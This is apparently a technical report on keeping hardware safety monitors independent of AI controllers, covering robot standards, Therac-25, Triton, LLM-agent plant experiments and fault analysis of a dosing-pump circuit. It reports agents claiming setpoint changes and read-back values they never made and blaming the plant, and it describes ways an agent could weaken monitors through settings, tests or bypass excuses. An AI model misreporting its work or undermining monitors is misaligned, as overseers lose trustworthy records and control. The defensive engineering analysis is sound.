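ISO 10218, which was thoroughly revised in February 2025, covers robot arms that stand safely without power. The old edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level d and Category 3, under which no single fault may remove the protection. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new edition largely drops this blanket rule and gives each function its own default level. For example, the default is level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, which a guard or sensor triggers. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only level b.

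On September 7, 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new edition to the list of standards that support the EU's Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows a listed standard can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The list expires on January 20, 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. Designers of robots going on sale after that date should check which standards the Commission has listed under the new regulation.

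### A prototype with two processors

STO can remove torque, but the system also needs a way to determine when to request it. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that stops a robot when a camera system detects a person too close to it. The researchers aimed for Category 3 and performance level d with low-cost hardware, but they don't claim that the prototype is certified.

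The prototype uses two identical computer boards, each with its own memory, power supply and watchdog (a timer that forces a safe state if the software hangs). Each board analyses the camera images with a neural network and produces its own stop signal. The boards also send each other regular "heartbeat" messages and measure each other's supply voltages.

A language model helped to turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into a formula during the design, but it plays no part while the robot is running. The boards check that the distance *d* between the person and the robot satisfies:

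*d* ≥ *v* × *T* + 1.5 × *b*

Here *v* is the greatest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, *T* is the system's reaction time, and *b* is the robot's longest braking distance. With an approach speed of 2 metres a second, a reaction time of 58 milliseconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the person must stay at least 0.42 metres away.

Huang and colleagues measured the reaction time over 10,000 cycles in three scenes. The averages were between 35 and 40 milliseconds. The longest time, which they call the worst case, was 57.7 milliseconds, but this is only the slowest cycle they observed. At 35 milliseconds each, 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, so a longer delay could easily occur in a year of operation.

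They also injected four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What detected it | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | Software | 52 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| Neural processor hangs | Software | 2 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Supply voltage drops | Voltage measurement | 38 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| Sensor fault | Software | 2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Most of the delay for a sensor fault comes from the software, which waits two seconds to avoid false alarms. A person approaching at 2 metres a second would cover 4 metres in that time. The other board should still detect the person, unless the same fault or glare affects its view.

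When one board restarts, the system depends on the other board alone for protection for about 40 seconds. If the robot keeps moving during that time, it is doubtful that the design meets the intent of Category 3. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes the earlier robot standard's requirement that the robot stay in a safe state until someone corrected the detected fault.

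Much of the protection still depends on software, which detected three of the four faults and also has to interpret the voltage measurements. More importantly, both boards use neural networks to recognise people. If they run the same model, both could miss a person in an unusual posture while every heartbeat and voltage looked normal. The second board therefore protects well against a hardware failure but poorly against a mistake that both boards make.

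NVIDIA separates the parts differently in a commercial robot platform it announced in 2026. The final stop decision runs on a safety processor that is isolated from the main AI computer and has its own power, clock and connections. But in NVIDIA's design for external cameras, AI software still detects people and sends those events to the safety processor. If a separate program detects blocked cameras or unfamiliar conditions, the robot returns to its onboard safety functions.

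Huang and colleagues' fault tests cover the computers and sensors but don't check whether the robot's motors stop when signaled. A complete monitor would connect the two boards' outputs to separate Safe Torque Off (STO) channels, check the drives' feedback, and measure joint movement with sensors that the AI controller can't alter.

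## Keeping the monitor independent of the AI controller

A monitor protects the reactor only if it keeps working when the AI controller goes wrong. The dosing pump's monitor has its own contactor, safety relay and level switch, but the two systems can still fail together. Water dripping into a cabinet can damage both a PLC and a safety relay, and a technician with a faulty test instrument can misadjust two flow meters.

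Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables two supposedly separate parts. Adding a second part protects only against failures that affect one part at a time. For example, a short circuit in the motor cable could weld both contactors, K1 and K2, shut. Their mirror contacts would correctly show that neither had opened, but the monitor would have no other contactor to open. Any calculation of the remaining risk has to allow for such events.

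An AI controller can also pass its mistakes to the monitor through a shared network or laptop. For each shared item, the designer has to check whether one event could damage both the controller and the monitor, and whether the controller could change the monitor through that item.

### A checklist of shared items

| Shared item | How sharing can defeat the monitor | Separation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
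| Sensor | A flow meter jams at zero, so the agent keeps dosing and the monitor sees nothing to stop | A separate sensor, preferably of another type | A second instrument and its calibration |
| Power supply | A fault raises the 24-volt supply far above its rating and damages both the PLC and the safety relay | A separate 24-volt supply for the monitor | One small power supply |
| Wiring | A crushed cable joins the two coil wires, so the PLC output that holds K1 closed also holds K2 closed | A separate cable on another route | Cable and labour, especially in an existing building |
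| Cabinet | Heat or water damages both systems, or someone working on the PLC disturbs the safety relay | A second, lockable cabinet | Space and longer cables |
| Processor | The PLC hangs with its outputs on, and the monitor's program hangs with it | A safety relay or a separate safety controller | Another device to buy and maintain |
| Network | The agent, or an intruder using its access, changes the monitor's trip setting | No connection, or a connection that only sends data out | Staff have to walk to the cabinet to change settings |
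| Configuration tools | The laptop that the agent uses to reprogram the PLC can also reprogram the monitor | A laptop used only for the monitor | A second laptop and offline updates |
| Maintenance staff | One technician misreads a drawing and makes the same wiring mistake on both contactors | Different people, or a test between the two jobs | Working time, which is scarce on a small site |

The shared sensor is especially dangerous because the same fault causes the emergency and hides it from the monitor. An agent that sees no flow has a good reason to run the pump longer. The level switch would eventually trip, but only after a large overdose. If the plant can afford only one flow meter, the designer can wire it to the monitor and give the PLC an isolated copy of the signal. The AI controller then can't alter the monitor's reading, although a jammed meter still gives both systems a false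 reading.

If the monitor and the AI controller share a power supply and it fails completely, K2 opens. They need separate supplies because an overvoltage on a shared one could damage both. The two supplies can run from the same mains, since losing the mains stops the feed pump. It also stops the coolant pump, so a reactor that may still hold unreacted ingredient needs another source of cooling.

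If a damaged cable joined the coil wires while the pump was off, the pump would start as soon as the safety relay energised K2, and someone would probably notice. If the damage happened during a dose, nothing visible would change, but the safety relay could not stop the pump while the agent kept commanding it to run.

For a single dosing pump, a separate cabinet for the monitor is probably the easiest item to compromise on. In a shared cabinet, a partition and a locked cover over the monitor's terminals prevent most accidental contact, but not damage from a fire or a failed cooling fan.

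Even with the network separated, the designer can let operators see whether K2 is open by wiring a spare contact on K2 to a PLC input. No software can send anything back through that contact.

Equipment that shares none of these items can still share a design. Two contactors from the same batch may have the same defect, just as the two boards in Huang and colleagues' robot prototype could both fail to recognise the same person.

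### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, relied on software for protection that its predecessor had in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdoses or their complications.

The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the weaker beam for electron treatment. Without the target and filter in place, the strong beam could injure a patient almost at once. One patient may have received 16,500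 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25. The new machine's computer positioned the turntable, read the switches that showed its position, and determined whether the beam could start. Control and monitoring therefore used the same sensors, processor and software.

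In two accidents at Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. One part of the program moved the turntable for electrons, but another part did not register the correction and left the beam set for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription. In the 1987 accident at Yakima, Washington, the program skipped its turntable check because a counter had passed 255 and returned to zero, which meant no check was needed.

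The Therac-20 had the same data-entry error that killed patients on the Therac-25 in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when new students were using it. The students triggered the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, but the independent circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

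After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty position switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. AECL modified the switch system and claimed that this reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. In September, the clinic's consultant recommended a position sensor independent of the computer, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one then, and four more patients received overdoses.

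A position sensor alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because the turntable was where the operator wanted it but the beam was wrong for that position. AECL's 1987 modifications addressed both turntable and beam faults with an independent position sensor, a hardware interlock on the turntable, and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation.

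Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause. They also criticise AECL's software engineering, its failure to follow up reports of injuries, and a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors.

### Triton

The Therac-25 had no separate monitor for most of these functions. A petrochemical plant in the Middle East used separate devices, programmable Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, to shut down its process in an emergency. The Triton attack of 2017 defeated that separation.

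According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety system, where they installed malware that altered the software in the safety controllers' memory. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so the controllers might not have shut the plant down in an emergency.

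Errors in the malware exposed it. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, a Schneider Electric representative dates this shutdown to August 4 and says the attackers probably did not intend it. The controllers' self-checks worked, but better-written malware might not have triggered them. The attackers later got into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

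One cause was that the attackers could reach the safety controllers from other networks. Another was that someone had left the physical key switch on the safety controller in program mode while the plant was running, according to Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Program mode permits changes to the controller's program. Dragos found that the malware did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in the product. However, the FBI describes a vulnerability that Schneider Electric addressed in a version released in June 2018. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

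The FBI's recommendations match several rows of the checklist. The FBI says safety systems should be on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, with gateways that only send data out. The computers that engineers use to program them should never connect to another network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises plants to remove and secure the switch's key, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode.

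Operators who give an AI agent access to a plant's control network and to an engineer's laptop may unknowingly give it the same route to the safety controller that the Triton attackers had to break in to use.

### Hardwired and programmable monitors

In a hardwired monitor, the wiring fixes the logic, so nobody can change it through a network. The monitor's possible faults are also easier to list. Leveson and Turner point out that hardware usually has far fewer ways to fail than software, so it is easier to protect against those failures. AECL's own safety review of the Therac-25 supports this. Inspecting the code that controlled the beam's scanning and energy could not give high confidence that the code was reliable, partly because it was so complex. AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

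However, a hardwired monitor can make only simple decisions. The level switch trips at the same height for every recipe, even if a more concentrated ingredient would be dangerous at a lower level. A programmable safety controller can apply a different limit to each recipe, compare the measured flow with the expected dose, and record the order of events before a trip. It can also send test pulses through its output wiring. In a plant with dozens of pumps, one well-organised program may be easier to check than hundreds of relays.

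Limits that vary by recipe can create a new link between the monitor and the AI controller. If the AI controller sends the monitor the name of the current recipe, the AI controller also chooses the limit. An operator should select the recipe at the monitor's own panel instead.

A hardwired monitor is the better choice for one dosing pump with a few fixed rules. A plant that needs a programmable monitor can still wire its most important trip, such as high temperature, directly into K2's coil circuit. K2 would then open at that temperature even if the monitor's program had failed or an attacker had changed it.

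The designer should also check whether a "hardwired" device contains software. Many modern safety relays contain a microprocessor, and some accept settings from a laptop. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Two AI agents running real equipment

In 2026, two research groups reported experiments in which language-model agents ran real equipment. Both groups put the agents' limits in the control software, not in a separate hardware monitor.

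Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on an air-handling plant of the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms dry. In each run, the agent could change one setpoint, such as the humidity target. A software layer checked every command in this order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
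4. Does the change respect the limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time?

The layer then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command. In 14 live runs, it refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so the agents partly learned the rules from the refusals. The agents reached the target in 12 runs.

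The agents' reports were much less reliable than the layer's log. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it included values it had supposedly read back. When it saw that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the official record should be the layer's log rather than the agent's account.

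The paper calls its live runs exploratory, with only a few trials per setting on one plant. It reports no deliberate attempt to defeat the layer.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write and run recipes for a sputtering machine, which builds up thin films in a vacuum chamber. The control software limited the agent in five ways. A licence setting enabled the agent interface, an access key determined which commands the agent could use, and a site-wide ceiling restricted every key. The software also checked each command against the key again and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to the operator panels.

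Nobody has deliberately tried to break these protections, and Penkov and colleagues do not claim that they would resist a determined attempt. They contrast this with a trapped-ion experiment whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own safety filter and found that one stage could be evaded. The paper discloses that its lead author owns the company that sells the sputtering machine's control software.

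The limits restrict the agent's commands, but they can't correct a wrong description of the machine. The configuration file swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, and the safety layer could not detect this. A researcher found the mistake before the agent ran the real machine. In a later run, the power reading stayed out of date while the supplies delivered 0 volts, so the agent couldn't see that the plasma had failed to start. When a fault paused a recipe, the gas kept flowing because the configuration did not define a safe state for a pause.

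Similar software on the dosing pump could refuse an excessive dose before K1 closed, but it would still share a processor with the AI controller and could not detect a welded K1.

### When AI writes the monitor's settings and tests

An AI agent can weaken a monitor without any electrical or network connection to it if people let the agent prepare the monitor's settings, work orders or test procedures. The dosing pump could be affected in several ways:

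- **Settings:** The agent recommends a trip level based on its own model of the reaction. If the model underestimates the heat, both the doses and the trip level will be too high.
- **Work orders:** The agent schedules maintenance around production and keeps postponing the test of K2, which requires a stop.
- **Test procedures:** The agent writes a test in which the operator presses STOP on the screen and checks that the pump stops. This tests K1, so K2 could be welded and the test would still pass.

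None of these requires the agent to have a harmful aim. A test can easily repeat a mistake in the design, as happened with the swapped valve labels at the sputtering machine. The researchers' emulator, a software copy of the machine, used the same configuration file, so recipes that were correct on the emulator were wrong for the real machine.

The dry-room experiment is also a reason to distrust test records, because an agent that invents read-back values could record a successful test that nobody performed. Vyas and colleagues note that current methods for automatically extracting information from engineering documents need human review when the documents are safety-critical.

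Engineers should therefore set the trip limits from the hazard analysis before they look at an AI's suggestions. They can then use the AI to look for gaps. The test of K2 should start with the pump running. The technician lifts the float by hand, checks that the pump stops, and confirms from K2's mirror contact that K2 has opened. A person who watched the test should sign the record. These steps take engineers' time, and reviewers may become careless if the AI's drafts are usually right.

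### Official guidance and law

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information.

They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points where a person must intervene. A plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and its safety procedures should cover failures of the AI.

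At one dose a minute, nobody could properly consider every command to the dosing pump before approving it. It makes more sense for people to approve changes to recipes and limits while the hardware monitor checks each dose.

The guidance is voluntary, and it offers little help with certification. CISA and its partners find that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. The three AI standards documents they highlight come from the European standards body ETSI and concern cybersecurity.

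In the EU, a manufacturer who plans to use AI in a safety function should check the design against the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. Keeping AI out of the monitor simplifies this check, because engineers can then assess the safety function with established methods.

### People who bypass safeguards

Someone can undo all the separation in the checklist by connecting a short piece of wire across the level switch. The safety relay will then receive a "normal" signal however full the reactor is. People usually do this for a practical reason, such as repeated false trips or a repair that requires the pump to run.

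The Therac-25 had a bypass built into its controls. For many faults, the machine only paused, and the operator could continue by pressing a single key, up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Error messages were often just a number that the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions and had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

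At Hamilton, the operator followed standard practice and pressed the key four times while the display showed "no dose". An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults stop the treatment completely, but AECL at first only reduced the number of retries from five to three.

If leaving the Triconex key in program mode saved engineers from turning it before each change, it was a similar shortcut. A lock or key protects the monitor only if people use it despite the inconvenience.

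AI can add to the pressure to bypass a monitor. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. An agent can also give an operator who wants to restart production a convincing excuse to bypass the monitor. If the dosing pump's agent finds no error in its doses, it may report that the level switch has probably stuck, much as the dry-room agent attributed the problem to the plant. Before anyone fits a wire to bypass the switch, a person should check the reactor level by a method that doesn't depend on the agent.

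Designers can reduce the temptation by fixing the causes of false trips and providing an official override for maintenance. On the dosing pump, this could be a key switch that lights a warning lamp, disconnects the AI controller from K1, and lets a technician run the pump only while holding down a button. The override should end automatically after a set time. After every repair, the technician should lift the float with the pump running and check that K2 opens, which will also reveal a wire left across the level switch by mistake.

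## Checking the circuit fault by fault

Lifting the float while the pump is running shows whether K2 opens. A short circuit across K1's mirror contact would hide the next weld, but the pump would still pass this test. To find out which faults a test misses, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of a circuit, they list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure, and what would reveal it.

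### How the analysis works

The analysis starts from a safety function, which is a statement of what the circuit must do. Hauke and colleagues note that a circuit with several safety functions may need a separate analysis for each. The dosing pump's monitor has two:

- Stop the pump if K1 fails to open.
- Stop the pump if the reactor is too full, whatever the AI controller commands.

The engineer then lists every part that could affect these functions, including wires and terminals, and takes the possible faults from a recognised list. For relays and contactors, ISO's 2026 draft of ISO 13849-2 lists the following:

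| Fault | Can a designer treat it as impossible? |
|---|---|
| All contacts stay in the energised position when the coil loses power | No |
| All contacts stay at rest when the coil gets power | No |
| A contact does not open | No |
| A contact does not close | No |
| The three terminals of a changeover contact short together | Yes, with large enough insulation distances and no loose metal that could bridge them |
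| Two pairs of contacts, or a contact and the coil, short together | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Make and break contacts are closed at the same time | Only with linked contacts |

A welded contact and a contact stuck partway both count as contacts that do not open. The draft has similar lists for wires, terminals, switches and electronic parts. A designer may rule out some short circuits between wires but may not rule out a broken wire.

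The engineer traces the effect of each way a part can fail, assuming everything else works. Each failure needs its own check because a test may reveal one and miss another in the same part. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a light barrier, a safety device whose output must switch off when someone interrupts its beam. A controller tests it by briefly switching off the light source. If a capacitor that suppresses electrical interference shorts, the output stays on during the test, which reveals the fault. If the capacitor fails open, interference could keep the output on, but there may be no interference during the test. Hauke and colleagues therefore count only half of the capacitor's dangerous failures as detectable.

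### The table for the dosing pump

The table below covers the contactors K1 and K2, the relay K3 that compares K1's coil with its mirror contact, the timer, the safety relay, the level switch, and their wiring. It leaves out the flow meter and the shut-off valve to show what can be learned from the contact readings alone. The comparison and the restart check both use the same mirror contact on K1.

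K1 switches every minute, so a fault that shows at the next start or stop goes undetected for about a minute. K2 may stay closed for a month, so a fault that shows at the next reset can go undetected for much longer. "Only by a test" means the fault would otherwise first show when someone needed the protection. "Never" means neither normal switching nor a test of the contacts would reveal the fault.

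| Fault | Effect | When it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| K1 welds | The pump keeps running after a stop command | Next stop, and K2 opens |
| K1 does not close | No feed (safe) | Next start, as a missing dose |
| K2 welds | K1 still works, but the monitor cannot stop the pump | Only by a test |
| K1 and K2 both weld | Neither contactor can stop the pump | Next stop, but the trip has no effect |
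| Dirt on K1's mirror contact | Reads "not off" when K1 is open (safe) | Next stop, as a false trip |
| Dirt on K2's mirror contact | Blocks the reset (safe) | Next reset |
| Wire to K1's mirror contact breaks | Reads "not off" when K1 is open (safe) | At once if K1 is off, otherwise at the next stop |
| Wire from K1's mirror contact touches a 24-volt wire | Always reads "off", which hides a later weld | Only by a test |
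| K1's link breaks and the mirror contact stays closed | Always reads "off" | Only by a test |
| K1's link cracks but still moves the mirror contact | May give way and read "off" when a weld strains it | Never |
| K1's auxiliary block is loose and does not engage | The contact does not move, so it always reads "off" | Only by a test |
| Someone fits an ordinary auxiliary block to K1 | Reads correctly until K1 welds, then may read "off" | Never |
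| K3 does not pull in | K2 opens during the dose (safe) | Next start |
| K3's make contact welds | Hides a later weld in K1 | Next reset, because K3's linked break contact blocks it |
| K3 is a type B relay, and its break contact is one of the unlinked ones | A weld in K3 may no longer block the reset | Never |
| The timer never runs out | The comparison cannot open K2 | Only by a test |
| One output contact in the safety relay welds | The other output contact still releases K2 | Next reset, through the safety relay's check of itself |
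| Wire to K2's coil touches a 24-volt wire | K2 stays closed whatever the safety relay does | Only by a test |
| Level switch sticks at "normal" | A high level does not open K2 | Only by a test |
| Level switch wire breaks | K2 opens (safe) | At once |
| A wire bypasses K1's main contacts | The pump runs whenever K2 is closed | Never |
| A wire bypasses both K1 and K2 | The pump runs even after a trip | Only by a test |

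Lifting the float with the pump running reveals four of the eight faults marked "only by a test": a welded K2, a short to K2's coil, a stuck level switch, and a wire bypassing both contactors. This can also free a float jammed by deposits, so the technician should record any stiffness.

The other four faults stop the monitor from detecting a weld in K1. A push-button that interrupts K3's coil would reveal them. If a technician presses it during a dose, K3 releases while K1 is still closed, the same combination a weld produces. The current should stop, and K2 should open once the timer runs out. If the pump keeps running, the comparison would not have detected a real weld either.

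Neither test reveals the four faults marked "never". An inspector can find two of them by comparing the parts with the drawings. IEC requires manufacturers to mark each relay with linked contacts as type A or type B to make this possible. A cracked link is harder to find, because it may move the contact correctly every time until a weld strains it. The manufacturer's failure analysis and type tests help protect against that fault, as does replacing the contactor before it wears out.

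#### When one fault is enough

A welded K2 affects the two safety functions differently. If the hazard is a weld in K1, the pump becomes unstoppable only when K2 welds too. When an agent keeps dosing, the AI controller is already holding K1 closed, so a welded K2 is the only fault needed. K1 and K2 are therefore not two independent ways to stop an overdose, because the AI controller commands K1.

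The shut-off valve in the dosing line fills this gap if the level trip releases it through a separate output. The pump may then push against a closed valve, so the line also needs protection from excess pressure.

The level switch is another single point of failure. ISO's draft treats a contact in such a switch as sure to open only if it has a direct opening action, and a float is normally too weak to break a weld. For the highest performance level, e, the draft does not let designers rule out mechanical faults in the switch and requires redundancy. A second float would provide it, and a trip from the flow meter might too.

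#### When both contactors weld

The monitor cannot open the circuit once both contacts have welded, so the designer has to make this fault unlikely. ISO's draft recommends switching contacts in series at different moments, so that one of them always switches without load. The pump's circuit does this at start-up, because K2 can close only while K1 is open. Where staggered switching is impossible, the draft accepts overload protection, such as a fuse, instead.

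### A feedback wire that always reads "closed"

Suppose that vibration wears through some insulation, and the wire from K1's mirror contact touches a 24-volt wire in the same cable:

1. At first nothing changes. The monitor normally receives current through the mirror contact when K1 is off and through K3 when K1 is on. The short circuit just adds another path.
2. Weeks later, K1 welds as it closes. At the end of the dose, the PLC switches off the coil and K3 releases. The mirror contact correctly stays open, but current still reaches the monitor through the short circuit, so the timer never starts.
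3. The pump runs for two hours, until the level switch trips and K2 opens.
4. An operator lowers the level and presses reset. The restart check uses the same wire, so K2 closes, and the pump starts at once without a command.

Without the short circuit, the comparison would have opened K2 at the end of the dose. Even if the comparison had failed, the restart check would have blocked the reset.

To find the short circuit before K1 welds, the monitor has to check that the "off" reading disappears when K1 switches on. K3 can't make this check because its circuit is designed to keep current flowing during a dose, but a safety controller that reads both the coil voltage and the mirror contact can. On a pump that doses every minute, the controller would find the short circuit within about a minute, so the table entry changes from "only by a test" to "next start".

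The controller has to read K1's contact separately to detect a short in K1's part of the feedback loop. K2's mirror contact is in the same loop and opens when K2 closes, so the loop opens as it should despite the short.

Test pulses would also reveal a steady 24 volts from another wire, and ISO's draft includes them among the ways to detect a short circuit between neighbouring wires. But they would not reveal a short circuit between the two wires on either side of the mirror contact, because the pulses would pass through it. The check at each start catches both kinds of short circuit.

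### A wire around the main contacts

Suppose an electrician bridges K1 to run the pump after a repair and forgets to remove the wire. With K2 closed, the pump runs continuously. When the agent commands a stop, K1's coil loses its voltage, K1 opens, K3 releases, and the mirror contact closes. All the readings agree and are correct, because K1 is open.

A better mirror contact or a stricter comparison would make no difference, because the readings are correct. If the level switch trips, K2 opens and stops the pump. But every contactor is then open, so the restart check accepts the reset and the pump starts again.

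As with any second supply path, the monitor needs a reading of motor current or flow, and a rule that opens K2 if either continues after K1 has opened. It can then detect the bypass at the next stop. If the wire also bypasses K2, a flow meter still detects the fault, but only the shut-off valve or the main isolating switch can stop the flow.

### Fault exclusion

ISO's list of wiring faults includes a short circuit between any two conductors, which has the same electrical effect as the forgotten wire. The list lets a designer exclude that fault if both conductors are inside a suitable electrical enclosure. K1 and its wiring are in a cabinet, so a designer could exclude the bypass without analysing it.

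The list was the right one, and the designer applied it correctly. Its exclusion of this fault is reasonable for worn insulation, because fixed wires in a good cabinet rarely touch, but that reason doesn't apply when someone connects a wire on purpose.

According to Hauke and colleagues, some safe control systems could not be built at reasonable cost without fault exclusions. They accept three kinds of reason for excluding a fault: it is technically improbable, several orders of magnitude less likely than other faults; general technical experience rules it out; or the requirements of the application and the particular hazard rule it out. ISO's draft requires designers to justify and document each exclusion, and an exclusion holds only while the parts work within their ratings.

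Wrongly excluding a fault is more harmful than an ordinary mistake in the table, such as listing the wrong effect. A reviewer can question a wrong effect, but an excluded fault usually has no row, so nobody designs a check for it or includes it in a test. The calculation of the remaining risk also omits the fault, because excluding it means assuming that the part will never fail in that way.

Several exclusions on the dosing pump could be wrong or become wrong:

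- **Moved wiring.** A designer excludes a short circuit to K2's coil wire because the wire never leaves the cabinet. Two years later, someone moves K2 to the pump room and runs the wire through an unprotected cable that also carries 24 volts. The exclusion no longer holds, but the document still contains it. A separate, protected cable would restore it.
- **Heat.** IEC requires relays with linked contacts to work at up to at least 55 °C. In a cabinet beside a hot reactor, K3 could exceed that temperature unless its manufacturer specifies a higher limit.
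- **Tin whiskers.** Thin metal needles can grow from pure tin surfaces on lead-free parts. ISO's draft gives their length as up to several hundred micrometres, enough to short closely spaced contacts. A designer has to consider them before excluding a short circuit.
- **The wrong kind of link.** The draft allows designers to exclude make and break contacts closing together if the contacts are linked, and refers to Annex L of the standard for contactor relays. That annex does not cover K1's main contacts. For K1, the justification has to rest on a mirror contact that meets Annex F, which the draft mentions elsewhere.

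Designers cannot exclude all of a component's faults just because it is "well-tried", meaning that it has a good record in similar uses or a design that has shown its reliability. Under ISO's draft, a main contactor can qualify as well-tried if the designer protects it from overload and short circuits and takes suitable measures to avoid failure, such as oversizing it. But the draft does not allow designers to exclude the fault in which a relay or contactor contact fails to open.

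K1 might not stay well-tried for long. The draft suggests that one way to oversize a device is to use no more than 10% of its electrical life. If K1 were rated for 100,000 operations, it would reach that limit of 10,000 in about a week at one dose a minute. The designer would need a contactor with a much longer life at the pump's small current, or an agent that doses less often.

A simple precaution is to keep excluded faults in the table and replace the effect of each with the reason for excluding it and the conditions under which that reason holds. Anyone who later moves a cable or replaces a relay can then see which exclusions depend on that part.

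### How hidden faults accumulate

Hauke and colleagues don't require designers to assume that two faults with different causes will occur at the same time, which they consider extremely unlikely. They count a fault and its direct consequences as one fault, and they also count several faults with a common cause as one.

Even under this rule, it is unsafe to ignore pairs of faults, because a hidden fault can remain until a second one occurs. If K2 welds in January and K1 welds in June, the pump has two welded contactors in June, even though the faults occurred five months apart. Testing K2 between those dates would have prevented this.

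The two highest categories in ISO 13849-1 differ largely in how they treat the accumulation of undetected faults. Both require that no single fault remove the protection. Category 3 requires the system to detect a single fault only where that is reasonably practicable, so undetected faults can accumulate until the protection is lost. Category 4 requires the system to detect each fault by the next time the protection is needed. If that isn't possible, an accumulation of undetected faults must not remove the protection. According to Hauke and colleagues, considering combinations of two faults may be enough in practice.

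To check for accumulated faults, the engineer can take each fault marked "only by a test" or "never", assume that it is already present, and go through the whole table again. For example, if K1's feedback wire is already shorted or the timer has failed, the first row changes because a weld in K1 is no longer detected at the next stop.

The unlinked contact on K3 takes one more step. With that mistake, K3's make contact can weld without blocking a reset, and K1 can then weld without opening K2. The sequence needs a mistake and two welds, but K3 switches as often as K1, and nothing in normal operation would interrupt the sequence. Pressing the test button on K3's coil would expose K3's weld, because current would keep flowing through the welded contact and the pump would not stop.

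### How one switch can hide another's fault

Some faults go undetected because a working part hides them. The technical report ISO/TR 24119 (2015) calls this fault masking and describes how it happens when several door switches share one safety relay.

In this example, a robot cell has two doors, A and B. Each door has a switch with two contacts that open when the door opens. The safety relay has two channels. Channel 1 runs in series through the first contact on each door, and channel 2 runs in series through the second. Opening either door should interrupt both channels. If only one channel turns off, the relay stops the robot and blocks a restart until both channels have turned off and back on.

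Now suppose that the first contact on door A no longer opens:

| Step | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens door A | On | Off | The robot stops, and the relay detects a fault |
| They close door A | On | On | The relay refuses to restart |
| Looking for the cause, they open door B | Off | Off | Both channels respond correctly |
| They close door B and press reset | On | On | The relay clears the fault, and the robot starts |

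The relay detected the fault, but a sensible attempt to find the cause cleared the relay's record of it. The robot now depends on one contact at door A. If the lever that works door A's switch later breaks, neither channel responds when someone opens that door, and the robot keeps moving.

The relay can also miss the fault from the start. If someone opens door B first, both channels are already off when they open door A. If they then close door A before door B, the faulty contact never causes a disagreement.

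Because of masking, ISO limits the credit that designers can claim for this kind of monitoring. The limits apply to diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect. The simplified method uses only the number of doors and how often people open them:

| Doors opened more than once an hour | Other doors | Highest diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 4 | Medium (90% to below 99%) |
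| None | 5 to 30 | Low (60% to below 90%) |
| None | More than 30 | None (below 60%) |
| 1 | 1 | Medium |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | Low |
| 1 | 5 or more | None |
| 2 or more | Any number | None |

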